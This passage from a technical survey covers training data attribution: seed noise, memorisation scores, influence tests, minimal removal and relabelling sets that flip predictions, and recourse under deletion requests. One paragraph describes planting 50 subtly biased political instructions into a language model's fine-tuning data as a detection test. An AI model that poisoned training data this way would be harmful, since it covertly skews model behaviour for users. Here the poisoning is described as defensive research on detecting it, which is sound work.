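For real networks, typical effects may be smaller still. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, using 40 seeds for each half. For a typical test image, the variance in score between seeds was 3.43 times the variance caused by changing the half. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained language models on random halves of other data sets, and the ratio was 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. This is consistent with the greater stability of pre-trained networks.

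If the effects of individual images add up, the CIFAR-10 figure implies that removing a typical image shifts a test score by roughly 0.5% of the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting that shift would take more than 600,000 models per condition. This suggests that retraining a few times after removing a randomly chosen image will tell us very little, but it doesn't rule out finding influential examples, since some images must have much larger effects.

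Chance variation also makes influence estimates look less accurate than they are. With a noise ratio of 3.43, a method that perfectly predicted the average effect of changing the training data would have a correlation of only 0.77 with results averaged over five seeds. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting its contribution. The correction reduces the number of training runs needed to evaluate a method over many subsets, but it can't show whether one particular removal caused a flip.

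### Memorisation and influence from random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use each trained model for every training example at once. They define how strongly a learning algorithm memorises example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P₋ᵢ(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the predicted class. The first probability is over models trained on the full data, and the second is over models trained without example i. If 95% of models classify an image correctly when trained on it, but only 20% do when trained without it, its memorisation score is 0.75. The example's influence on a test point is the same difference, calculated for the test point's input and label.

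Estimating these scores directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard error below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so for any example they could compare the roughly 70% of models trained on it with the rest. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With 4,000 models, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most about 1.7 percentage points, so an effect of two points would be hard to tell from zero.

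Feldman and Zhang looked for much larger effects in ImageNet, where about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. They searched for pairs in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and its inclusion in training raised the probability of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. This is good evidence that some single examples have a real and fairly local influence. A comparison of two individual models could easily miss such an influence or show one that isn't real.

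The estimates differ somewhat from leave-one-out effects, though, because a random 70% of the data contains less redundancy than the full set. Suppose a training image has one near-duplicate, and removing both lowers the probability of a correct prediction by 50 percentage points, while removing either one alone changes nothing. The near-duplicate is missing from 30% of the random subsets, so the image's estimated influence is about 15 percentage points, although its leave-one-out influence on the full data is zero.

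Images with high memorisation scores were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled images. Most networks classify such an image correctly if trained on it and incorrectly if not, so removing it moves the boundary across it. Its margin in the original network can therefore be misleading, since the image may seem safely on the correct side only because the network memorised it. For networks that fit nearly all their training data, it would make more sense to measure an example's distance from the boundary in models trained without it.

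Feldman and Zhang also tried a version that needs less computation, in which they trained the whole network once and then retrained only its last layer on the subsets. This version failed completely to detect memorised examples. That failure is another reason to be cautious about Deng and colleagues' results, which also came from a network with fixed earlier layers.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

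The average effect of removing an example doesn't always show which example matters more. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, imagine two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest, so the average effects are equal. A developer who plans to retrain once would probably prefer to remove the first, but one who plans to train many models and keep the best would prefer to remove the second.

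Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily we can tell the two distributions of models apart. Someone trains a model either with or without the example and shows us one result, such as its loss on a test point. We have to guess whether the example was missing. Let α be the probability of wrongly guessing that it was missing, and β the probability of failing to notice when it was. If the results follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the influence is

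μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. μ is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations, with a sign for its direction. If we accept false alarms 5% of the time, we detect the removal in 26% of cases when μ is 1 and in 91% when μ is 3. The rise from 50% to 52% in the earlier example corresponds to a μ of 0.05, and we would detect that removal in only 5.5% of cases, barely more often than by guessing. Panda and colleagues prove that the normal case is a good approximation when training consists of many nearly identical steps.

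Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrained models, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single training run. At intervals during training, it measures how closely the loss gradients of a random batch align with the gradient of the test point, once with the example in the batch and once without. It subtracts a baseline obtained from a second network, then looks for the threshold that best separates the two sets of measurements.

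On MNIST with 20% of the labels made wrong, f-INE found mislabelled images about as well as TracIn and better than influence functions. In the larger test, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They did the same for abortion in a separate test. For Biden, f-INE ranked over 60% of the planted instructions among the most influential 20% of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less on average over three seeds.

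These results are useful for cleaning data, but they don't show that f-INE measures influence as it defines it. The definition compares models trained with and without the example, whereas the algorithm takes all its measurements from networks trained with the example. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest μ also tends to make examples with no influence appear to have some. As with Grad-Cos, scores that agree across seeds can still be wrong. Checking them would require retraining many times without individual examples and comparing the resulting distributions, and f-INE was designed to avoid that computation.

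## The smallest set of removals that flips a given prediction

In a linear classifier, most predictions survive the removal of any single training example. A removal set for a given prediction is a group of training examples whose joint removal flips it, and the size of the smallest such set is a measure of how much data the prediction depends on. Yang and colleagues studied smallest removal sets for logistic regression, where retraining once is enough to confirm a flip.

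### Finding a removal set

Checking every possible set is hopeless. Their film-review data has 6,920 training examples, which makes about 55 billion different sets of three. Yang and colleagues instead use influence functions. Their simpler algorithm makes one pass through the data:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the test point's predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples so that the removals with the largest effect towards the threshold come first.
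3. Add examples to the set in this order, summing their estimated effects, until the total is enough to cross the threshold.
4. If the total never crosses the threshold, report that no set was found.

Suppose the predicted probability is 60%, the threshold is 50%, and the largest estimated effects are −5, −3, −3 and −1 percentage points. The first three add up to −11 points, which would bring the probability down to 49%, so the algorithm stops with a set of three.

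The iterative version then tries to shrink this set. It estimates what the parameters would be without the whole set, uses them to recalculate each member's effect, and looks for a smaller subset whose removal should still flip the prediction. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. The recalculated effects tend to be larger, for the same reason that the Newton correction increases the estimate for a single removal.

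If retraining without the final set flips the prediction, the smallest removal set can't be larger than this one, but it may well be smaller. Both algorithms consider only examples with large estimated effects of their own, and a smaller set might include an example that has almost no effect by itself. The sizes they find are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum. If retraining doesn't flip the prediction, the set gives no bound at all. (A set of one that works is always the smallest possible.)

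### Results on five text tasks

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five text-classification tasks. The table shows their results for bag-of-words features, which record the words in a text but ignore their order. The two middle columns are for the iterative version. The average sizes cover only the test points for which the algorithms found a set.

| Task | Training texts | Accuracy | Set found | Flip confirmed by retraining | Average size, one pass | Average size, iterative |
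|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 97% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Emotion (joy or sadness) | 9,025 | 77% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 87% | 67% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 70% | 99% | 91% | 345 | 177 |

The average iterative set contains between 1% and 4% of the training data, but many are much smaller, with only tens of examples. For comparison, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, report that relabelling fewer than 2% of the examples is always enough to flip a prediction.

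Shrinking the sets made them somewhat less reliable. For tweets, retraining confirmed flips for 98% of test points with the one-pass sets and 91% with the iterative ones. This is probably because the iterative version calculates effects as if the whole candidate set were already removed, which can exaggerate the effect of removing only part of it. The sets were also less reliable when the features came from the language model BERT. For tweets, the iterative version then found a set for 90% of test points, but only 68% flipped.

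The success rate was lowest on the tasks with the highest accuracy. The search failed for 88% of the essay grades, but this is weak evidence that those grades are very robust. Removing every training example of the predicted class nearly always flips a prediction, so removal sets almost certainly exist for these essays too. The algorithm may miss them because it adds up changes in probability, which it estimates from the slope of the logistic curve at the original prediction. That slope is very small for confident predictions. Moving a prediction from 99% to 50% takes a shift in score of about 4.6, but extrapolating from the slope at 99% gives 49.5. For a prediction that starts at 60%, the two figures are about 0.41 and 0.42. Adding up changes in score instead would avoid this error.

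A confident prediction can have a small removal set, because the size of the set depends on how far each removal shifts the score as well as on the score's distance from the boundary. Suppose one test point has a score of 2, and 20 training examples each contribute 0.1 to it. If the effects add up, removing those 20 brings the score to the boundary. Another test point has a score of 0.5, but no removal shifts it by more than 0.005, so reaching the boundary takes at least 100 removals. This would explain the many exceptions that Yang and colleagues found to the overall correlation between confidence and set size.

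On the film reviews, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which 50 to 3,000 examples to remove. Removing the examples with the largest estimated effect on the prediction changed the predicted probabilities more than removing those whose features or loss gradients were most similar to the test point's.

In the film-review case from the first section, the removal set contained a single negative review. Yang and colleagues give a second case from the essay data, in which a human grader gave an A to an essay about a brave cyclist but the model predicted a lower grade. Removing one lower-graded training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the model's prediction to an A. Both test points were probably very close to the boundary, since the models are linear.

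### Why single effects do not add up

When training examples are redundant, adding up the effects of removing each one can give a very poor estimate of the effect of removing them all. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* with a drawing in which removing either of two nearly identical examples hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely.

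We can check this with the five-point support vector machine from earlier, which has negative examples at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1, 1.2 and 4. The test point at 0.5 has a score of 0.5.

| Removed examples | New boundary | New score at 0.5 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | positive |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| 1 and 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 | negative |

The single effects add up to −0.14, but the joint effect is −0.9. No other single removal lowers the score, so an algorithm that sums single effects would report that no set of removals flips the prediction, even if those effects were exact. But if we recalculate the effects after removing the example at 1, we find that also removing the example at 1.2 flips the prediction.

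Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive how large the discrepancy can be in linear regression. If the training set contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all of them changes a prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.1, the ratio is 2.25, slightly more than the 2 we would get by adding. With a leverage of 0.4 it is 6, and it grows without limit as the leverage approaches 0.5, where the rest of the data has almost no say in that direction. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. The opposite can also happen, which they call cancellation: two removals that each raise a prediction can raise it less together than one of them does alone.

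They prove that both effects can defeat a ranking based on exact single effects. Recalculating the effects after each removal partly solves the problem, and it helped in their experiments with classifiers and neural networks, but it takes more computation and can still fail. If the example at 1.2 were an exact copy of the one at 1, removing either alone would not change the support vector machine, so nothing would lead the algorithm to start with them. An efficient method that always finds the best set may not exist. Hu and colleagues point out that a closely related problem in linear regression is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

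On real data, adding up effects works better than these examples suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the estimates for logistic regression as inaccurate as possible. For each of five data sets, they chose 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. Many groups consisted of examples that shared a feature value, clustered together, or had a large estimated influence on the same test point. The estimated and actual effects still ranked the groups in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

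However, the estimates usually understated the effects, so an algorithm that relies on them will tend to remove more examples than necessary, and retraining will then usually confirm the flip. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose one-pass sets were larger but more reliable. A Newton step for the whole group was much more accurate, but it requires a separate calculation for every group. Koh and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the ranking works so well. They constructed artificial data on which the plain estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, so the correlation must depend on some property of real data sets. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes failures even on natural data, after the removal of a surprisingly small fraction.

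### Leave-one-out rankings in boosted trees

Exact leave-one-out retraining can be worse than an approximation at finding sets of training examples whose removal changes a prediction. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested this on 22 data sets in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. They used gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. For 100 test examples from each data set, they ranked the training examples with several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and measured the loss on the test example.

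Leave-one-out retraining correctly identified the single most influential example. But removing the two examples it ranked highest raised the loss less, on average, than removing only the top one. For removals of between 0.1% and 2% of the training data, its ranking did only slightly better than a random one.

Brophy and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the trees. Removing one example can change the questions a tree uses to split the data, which can have a large effect on one prediction. The next removal may change the questions again and undo that effect. LeafRefit keeps the questions fixed and recalculates only the trees' outputs. It is less accurate for a single removal but found more effective sets. Recalculating after each removal improved both methods, and LeafRefit still did better for larger sets.

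These tests measured loss, not how many predictions flipped. Their results suggest that part of the effect of removing one example depends on which other examples are present, much as the effect in a neural network can depend on the random seed. That part is a real effect on the model in question, but it doesn't help predict what removing a group of examples will do.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole set of training examples by how much more uncertain a network's prediction would become without it. Calculating this for many sets takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a faster version that measures how much a set would reduce uncertainty if the model trained on that set alone. Under this version, the second of two near-duplicates tends to add little to a set's score. This is useful for showing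 someone a varied selection of relevant training data, but a removal set may need to contain both. In tests that removed the top-ranked examples and retrained, the faster version was competitive with other methods.

### Contesting a decision

Yang and colleagues propose that people could use removal sets to challenge automated decisions. The writer of the cyclist essay could argue that an essay about a memoir has nothing to do with theirs and shouldn't have kept them from getting an A. A removal set supports this argument better than a list of influential examples, because it shows that the decision would have been different without the examples in the set.

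The argument is weaker when the test point is very close to the boundary. If its score is −0.001, many different single removals may each flip the prediction, and there may be nothing wrong with any of the removed examples. The removal set then shows mainly that the decision was close, which the predicted probability would also have shown. Closeness may be a good reason for a person to review the decision, but that reason would also apply to students who only just received an A and could lose it after one removal. Removal sets add more information when the prediction is confident but depends on a few questionable examples.

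One prediction can also have several removal sets with no examples in common. Suppose a three-neighbour classifier predicts a class by two votes to one, and the fourth-nearest example belongs to the other class. Removing either of the two majority neighbours flips the prediction, so each is a removal set of size one. A person contesting the decision could pick the neighbour with the more dubious label, while the organisation could point to the other and say its label is good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that when training is random, the set may also depend on the seed.

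The examples in a set are influential but not necessarily mistaken, so somebody still has to judge their labels and relevance. This is easy when the set contains one training essay, but few students would manage it with 134, the average set size for the essay task. For most essays, the algorithm found no set. Yang and colleagues are also sympathetic to the view that an organisation shouldn't use a model for decisions where people would need such a procedure.

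### Deletion requests and advice to rejected applicants

Removals also happen for legal reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to delete their data, and the organisation may then have to retrain its models. This can affect other people who have received advice based on the old model. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would approve the loan if her salary were $5,000 higher. Researchers call such advice recourse. If the bank deletes someone else's record and retrains before she gets the raise, the new model may reject her even at the higher salary.

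Recourse is especially vulnerable because it usually recommends the smallest change that gets the applicant across the boundary. An applicant who follows it ends up just past the boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can flip the prediction back.

In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) looked for the deletions that would invalidate the most advice. Their greedy algorithm tries each deletion in turn, keeps the most harmful one, refits the model and repeats. It therefore accounts for interactions between examples, but it can't guarantee finding the worst possible set. The main experiments used data on law students' grades and on home-equity loans, with the median score as the threshold for a favourable outcome.

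With a linear model, deleting about five training examples invalidated up to 95% of the advice. With a kernel model that approximates a very wide neural network, this took about nine deletions. Random deletions invalidated far less of the advice. The paper's abstract gives the number of deletions as two and its list of contributions gives it as one, but the main results support the higher figures.

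A handful of deletions can affect many people because the advice aims at the same target score for everyone. People who follow it end up with scores just above the threshold, so if a deletion lowers those scores even slightly, most of them drop below it again. Unlike a removal set found for one person, a single set of deletions here flips many predictions at once. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried leaving the most critical records out of the training data from the start, but this reduced the share of invalidated advice by at most 6 percentage points.

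A more direct solution is to recommend a slightly larger change. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, reverse the removal-set problem. They fix the number of deletions, k, and look for the smallest change in the applicant's features that satisfies

f(x) + (sum of the k most negative estimated shifts) ≥ δ

Here f(x) is the applicant's score after following the advice, and δ is a safety margin for errors in the estimate. For logistic regression with a penalty, they prove that a suitable δ makes the advice valid after any k deletions, if a solution exists. The additional change required is at most proportional to k/n, so it is small when only a few examples are deleted from a large training set.

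They tested this on credit, income and criminal-justice data, removing between 0.5% and 5% of the training records at random, 100 times for each percentage. With logistic regression, all the advice remained valid in almost every setting. Ordinary recourse, which recommends the smallest change, became invalid far more often, even with 0.5% of the records removed. The protection increased the average size of the recommended change by about 10% on the income and criminal-justice data and 65% on the smaller credit data set.

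These tests don't establish protection against the worst deletions, because the experiments removed records at random and set the margin δ to zero. The method adds up the effects of single removals, which usually understates the effect of removing the records together, so a zero margin could be too small if the deleted records were the critical ones.

With neural networks, the results varied by data set. Krishna and colleagues found that their method gave more reliable advice than the alternatives on the criminal-justice data, but on the income data it did no better than an existing method designed to withstand small changes in a model's parameters. On the credit data, the advice from every method became 100% valid once the researchers had removed enough records. That test included only 27 rejected applicants, and the boundary had probably moved so far that the retrained networks approved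 all of them.

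## Changing labels instead of removing examples

Relabelling a training example usually moves a classifier's boundary further than removing the example does. The difference is larger when the model fitted the example well under its original label. Relabelling and removal have nearly the same effect for a badly misclassified example, but relabelling can have many times the effect for a safely classified one. Relabelling an example can therefore move the boundary even when removing it would change almost nothing.

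### The size of the two pulls

In logistic regression with labels of 1 and 0, example i contributes (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ to the sum of the loss gradients, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class 1. Removing the example withdraws this contribution, which changes the sum by

|pᵢ − yᵢ| × ‖xᵢ‖

Relabelling replaces yᵢ with 1 − yᵢ, so the example's contribution becomes (pᵢ − 1 + yᵢ)xᵢ. Subtracting the old contribution cancels pᵢ and leaves (2yᵢ − 1)xᵢ, so the size of the change is ‖xᵢ‖ whatever the model predicted. For a positive example with a predicted probability of 0.95, relabelling removes a contribution of size 0.05‖xᵢ‖ and adds one of size 0.95‖xᵢ‖ in the opposite direction, for a total change of ‖xᵢ‖.

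The influence formula turns this into a shift in a test point's score:

Δ ≈ −(2yᵢ − 1) × xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ / n

The estimate for removal uses the residual, yᵢ − pᵢ, where the estimate for relabelling uses 2yᵢ − 1. These two factors always have the same sign, so removal and relabelling move the score in the same direction. Relabelling moves it 1/|pᵢ − yᵢ| times as far. This ratio is 2 for an example on the boundary, 20 for an example the model predicts correctly with 95% confidence, and about 1.05 for an example whose label has a predicted probability of 5%.

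This first-order result assumes that the parameters move only a little. We can compare it with exact answers for 100 training examples with identical features and no penalty on the parameters. In that case, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative labels.

| Positive labels out of 100 | Shift from removing one positive | Shift from relabelling it | Exact ratio | First-order ratio |
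|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | −0.011 | −0.193 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 50 | −0.020 | −0.040 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.105 | −0.116 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The approximation gets worse with fewer examples. With nine positive labels out of ten, the first-order ratio is 10 but the exact ratio is 6.9. Most of the error is in the estimate for relabelling. Changing a safe example's label moves the score towards zero, where the logistic loss curves more sharply, so the score moves less than estimated.

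The residual doesn't appear in the relabelling formula, so to first order an example's distance from the boundary doesn't affect what relabelling it does. Only its features and its similarity to the test point matter. Kabra, Robie and Branson define influence through relabelling in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*. They compare the predictions of classifiers trained with an example labelled +1 and classifiers trained with the same example labelled −1. They approximate this by measuring how often classifiers of similar accuracy put the training example and the test point in different classes. In their method, "near" means near the test point, regardless of where the boundary is.

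### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

In a support vector machine, removing an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change the model, but relabelling it can put it on the wrong side of the boundary, where its weight in the solution takes the maximum value, C. In the earlier four-point example, with negative examples at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 4, removing the example at 4 leaves the boundary at 0. If we relabel it as negative instead, no boundary can separate the classes, and the soft-margin solution is f(x) = −1 for every input. The prediction for the test point at 0.5 therefore changes from positive to negative.

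That outcome is so extreme because there are few other examples to offset the relabelled one. Suppose instead that the training set has three copies of the example at 1 and two of the one at −1, with C = 1. After we relabel the example at 4, the boundary stays at exactly 0. The combined weight of the support vectors at 1 rises from 0.5 to 3, and that of the ones at −1 rises from 0.5 to 2, which balances the effect of the relabelled example. Relabelling a non-support vector can therefore move the boundary, but redundant examples can prevent this.

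A one-nearest-neighbour classifier has no such protection. Relabelling an example flips the prediction for every input closer to it than to any other training example, however many similar examples are nearby. Removing the example flips the prediction only for those of these inputs whose second-nearest example has a different label. On the same four points, relabelling 4 makes every prediction above 2.5 negative, while removing it changes no predictions.

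Removing a training example changes the retrained model's predictions mainly when the example is near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. In a support vector machine, removal changes predictions only if the example is a support vector. Relabelling can also change predictions when the example is correctly classified and far from the boundary, as most training examples are in an accurate model.

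### Exact answers for least squares

For one type of linear classifier, we can find the smallest set of label changes that flips a prediction exactly. A least-squares classifier fits a linear score to labels of +1 and −1 by minimising the squared error, then predicts the class from the score's sign. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use the fact that its score is a weighted sum of the training labels:

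f(x) = Σ zᵢyᵢ, where zᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The weights zᵢ don't depend on the labels, so relabelling example i shifts the score by exactly −2zᵢyᵢ, and the effects of several label changes add up. We can therefore find the smallest set of label changes that flips the prediction by ranking the examples by how far relabelling each would move the score towards the boundary, then relabelling from the top of the list until the score changes sign. This method doesn't work for removal, because removing an example changes X, the matrix of training features, and with it the weights of all the other examples.

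Meyer and colleagues calculated how many test predictions could flip if a given share of the training labels were wrong. Their data covered mortgage approvals, whether people in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, and handwritten 1s and 7s.

| Share of labels changed | Mortgages | Income | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.25% | 11.9% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 38.7% | 49.3% | 15.6% |
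| 2% | 66.3% | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 6% | 100% | 99.3% | 93.0% |

These are worst-case figures because the calculation picks the most damaging labels separately for each test point. Random mistakes in 1% of the labels would flip far fewer than half of the income predictions. Still, if a bank suspects that 1% of its labels are wrong but doesn't know which ones, it can't rule out a different decision for more than a third of its applicants.

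Knowing which labels are in doubt greatly narrows the range. If any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, no prediction was safe. When Meyer and colleagues allowed changes only from low to high income for Black people, over 95% of predictions were safe, mainly because Black people made up less than 2% of the data. When they allowed changes only from high to low income for White people, who made up more than 80% of the data, over 60% were safe. In four of the five US states they examined, predictions for men were consistently safer than those for women.

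### Relabelling sets for texts and loans

Logistic regression has no exact shortcut of this kind, so Yang, Xu and Yu adapted the one-pass removal algorithm from the previous section. Their version ranks training examples by the estimated effect of relabelling each one instead of removing it. It differs from the original only in the gradient it uses, which is the difference between the example's loss gradients under its old and new labels.

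On clean data, relabelling took far fewer examples on average than removal:

| Task | Removed | Relabelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 440 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews | 637 | 139 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech | 412 | 49 | 8.4 |

The difference is in the direction the derivation predicts, but the ratios are less certain. The algorithm adds up the effects of single examples, which tends to make removal sets larger than necessary and may explain part of the gap.

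Another problem with the film-review figure is that Yang and colleagues reported an average set size of 151, not 637, in the earlier study of removal. Compared with 151, relabelling would reduce the set by only about 8%. The two studies' averages for hate speech are nearly the same, at 415 and 412.

Neither study explains the mismatch, and the obvious causes don't account for it. Both 151 and 415 come from the iterative algorithm with bag-of-words features. Switching to the one-pass algorithm raises the film average only to 247, and using BERT features as well raises it to 484. The averages also exclude test points for which the algorithm found no set, which were 22% of the film reviews in the earlier study. Including them could raise the film average considerably, but the earlier study excluded even more of the hate-speech points, and that average hardly changed. A different penalty on the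 parameters might have affected one task more than the other, but this is a guess. With the mismatch unexplained, the hate-speech ratio is better supported than the film-review ratio.

Relabelling sets are easier to find than removal sets, but less reliable. A preprint of the relabelling study, *Relabel Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang and Yu, 2023), gives success rates that we can compare with those of the one-pass removal algorithm. All percentages below are shares of test points, with bag-of-words features.

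| Task | Removal: set found | Removal: flip confirmed | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 12% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 65% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweet sentiment | 99% | 98% | 100% | 75% |

After retraining, nearly all the sets proposed for removal flipped the prediction, but only 51% to 88% of the sets proposed for relabelling did, depending on the task and features. Yang, Xu and Yu's statement that relabelling fewer than 2% of the examples is always enough is therefore too strong, at least as a description of what their algorithm achieves.

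One possible reason is curvature. Removing examples reduces it, which is why removal sets tend to be larger than necessary. Relabelled examples, however, stay in the training set and keep contributing curvature. If they were safely classified before, they contribute more as the boundary approaches them, so the estimate can overstate the effect and the algorithm can stop too early.

### Label noise and the size of the set

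Flipping a prediction may take fewer label changes if some labels are already wrong. Yang and Yu tested this on chest X-rays, with a classifier that distinguishes lungs with an opacity from normal ones. When they flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell from 85% to 84%, 82% and 79%, and the average relabelling set shrank from 444 examples to 82, 38 and 19. These averages cover test points whose predictions they managed to flip at the different noise levels.

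A simple count explains only part of this shrinkage. With 100 identical examples that should all be positive, it takes 50 label changes to reach the boundary. It takes 40 if 10 labels are already wrong, and 20 if 30 are. By this reasoning, 30% noise should shrink the set to 40% of its original size, but it shrank to about 4%. Wrong labels scattered among varied images presumably also weaken the features the classifier relies on, so each remaining prediction has less consistent support.

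The size of the set could therefore reveal label noise that barely affects accuracy. Yang and Yu split the X-ray training data into two random halves and trained a model on each. The average set sizes were 146 and 141. Flipping 10% of the labels in the second half reduced its average to 48. But set sizes vary a lot between tasks and models, so this check needs comparable data already known to be clean.

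The examples in a relabelling set can also help explain where an error came from. Yang and Yu added an artificial race feature to the loan data, assigned at random, and relabelled 90% of the qualified Black applicants in the training set as defaulters. Among qualified test applicants whom the model wrongly rejected, examples with corrupted labels made up an average of 60% of the relabelling set for Black applicants and 23% for White applicants. Yang and Yu knew which labels were corrupted, but with real data somebody would have to inspect the set and judge the labels.

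Kabra and colleagues built a tool for this kind of inspection. The user selects a misclassified example and sees the training examples with the most influence on it. If their labels are wrong, the user can correct them. If the labels are right but come from both classes, the model may lack the features to tell the classes apart. If no training example has much influence, the training data may contain nothing similar. On a training set of 11,407 examples, preparing the tool took 22 seconds, and comparing a selected example with 1,000 others took 2 seconds. In a system for training behaviour classifiers, the tool helped a user find and remove label noise, which greatly improved predictions on new data.

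In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang propose relabelling harmful training examples instead of discarding them. The derivation suggests that if a logistic regression gives a wrong label a probability of only 5%, correcting the label moves the boundary just 5% further than deleting the example. It also suggests that the difference is much larger when the model has fitted the wrong label, because the example's residual is then small.

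### Neural networks

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) compared removal and relabelling in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained about 300,000 networks on random halves of the training images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts a network's margin on that image based on which training images were present. The training images with the largest weights are those that most support the correct prediction.

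For each of 300 test images, researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 of the most supportive training images, trained 20 networks on the remaining data each time, and estimated how many removals made the average margin negative. When they removed 20% more images than estimated and retrained, 92% of the test images were misclassified. For half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

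They then kept the most supportive images in the training set but relabelled them as the most likely wrong class for the test image, according to the networks. Half of the predictions flipped after 35 or fewer images were relabelled, about a seventh of the number that had to be removed. Because each result averages 20 networks, chance variation in training is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The images were ranked by their support for the prediction, a ranking designed for removal, so one designed for relabelling might need even fewer changes.

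These experiments compare removing groups of examples with relabelling groups of examples. Comparing a single removal with 35 relabelled images would be misleading, because any difference could come from the number of examples alone. The advantage of relabelling can also change with the number of examples. Among the 100 identical examples with 95 positive labels, relabelling one positive example shifts the score 18 times as far as removing it. But flipping the prediction takes 46 relabelled examples or 91 removed ones, a ratio of only 2. Each removal slightly increases the residuals of the remaining positive examples, so later removals have more effect.

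### Searching for labels that flip a person's prediction

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (February 2026), Kim, Mitchell and Wang study how changing one or several training labels affects small neural networks. They search for an altered training set that would give a particular person a different prediction. They use datasets common in fairness research, such as records of loans, exam results and criminal justice.

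Their method scores each training example in two ways. The first score is the size of the example's least-squares weight zᵢ, as in the method of Meyer and colleagues, and serves as a rough guide to how the example's label affects the network. The second is the share of the network's neurons that are in the same state, active or inactive, for the training example and the test case. They rank the examples by the average of the two scores, change the labels of the top-ranked ones, retrain, and check whether the prediction has flipped. Manually designed filters restrict which test cases they examine and which labels they may change. For instance, a filter can allow changes only to training examples from the same protected group as the test case.

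On the three smallest data sets, they changed one label at a time and could also check the method by trying every eligible label. On the others, they changed up to 0.1% of the labels, making ten attempts at each number of changes.

| Data set | Training examples | Most labels changed | Test cases | Flips found by trying every label | Flips found by the method | Flips found by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
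| Salary | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 389 | 1 | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 |
| German Credit | 600 | 1 | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 |
| Compas | 3,702 | 4 | 200 | – | 27 | 10 |
| Default | 18,000 | 18 | 200 | – | 18 | 5 |
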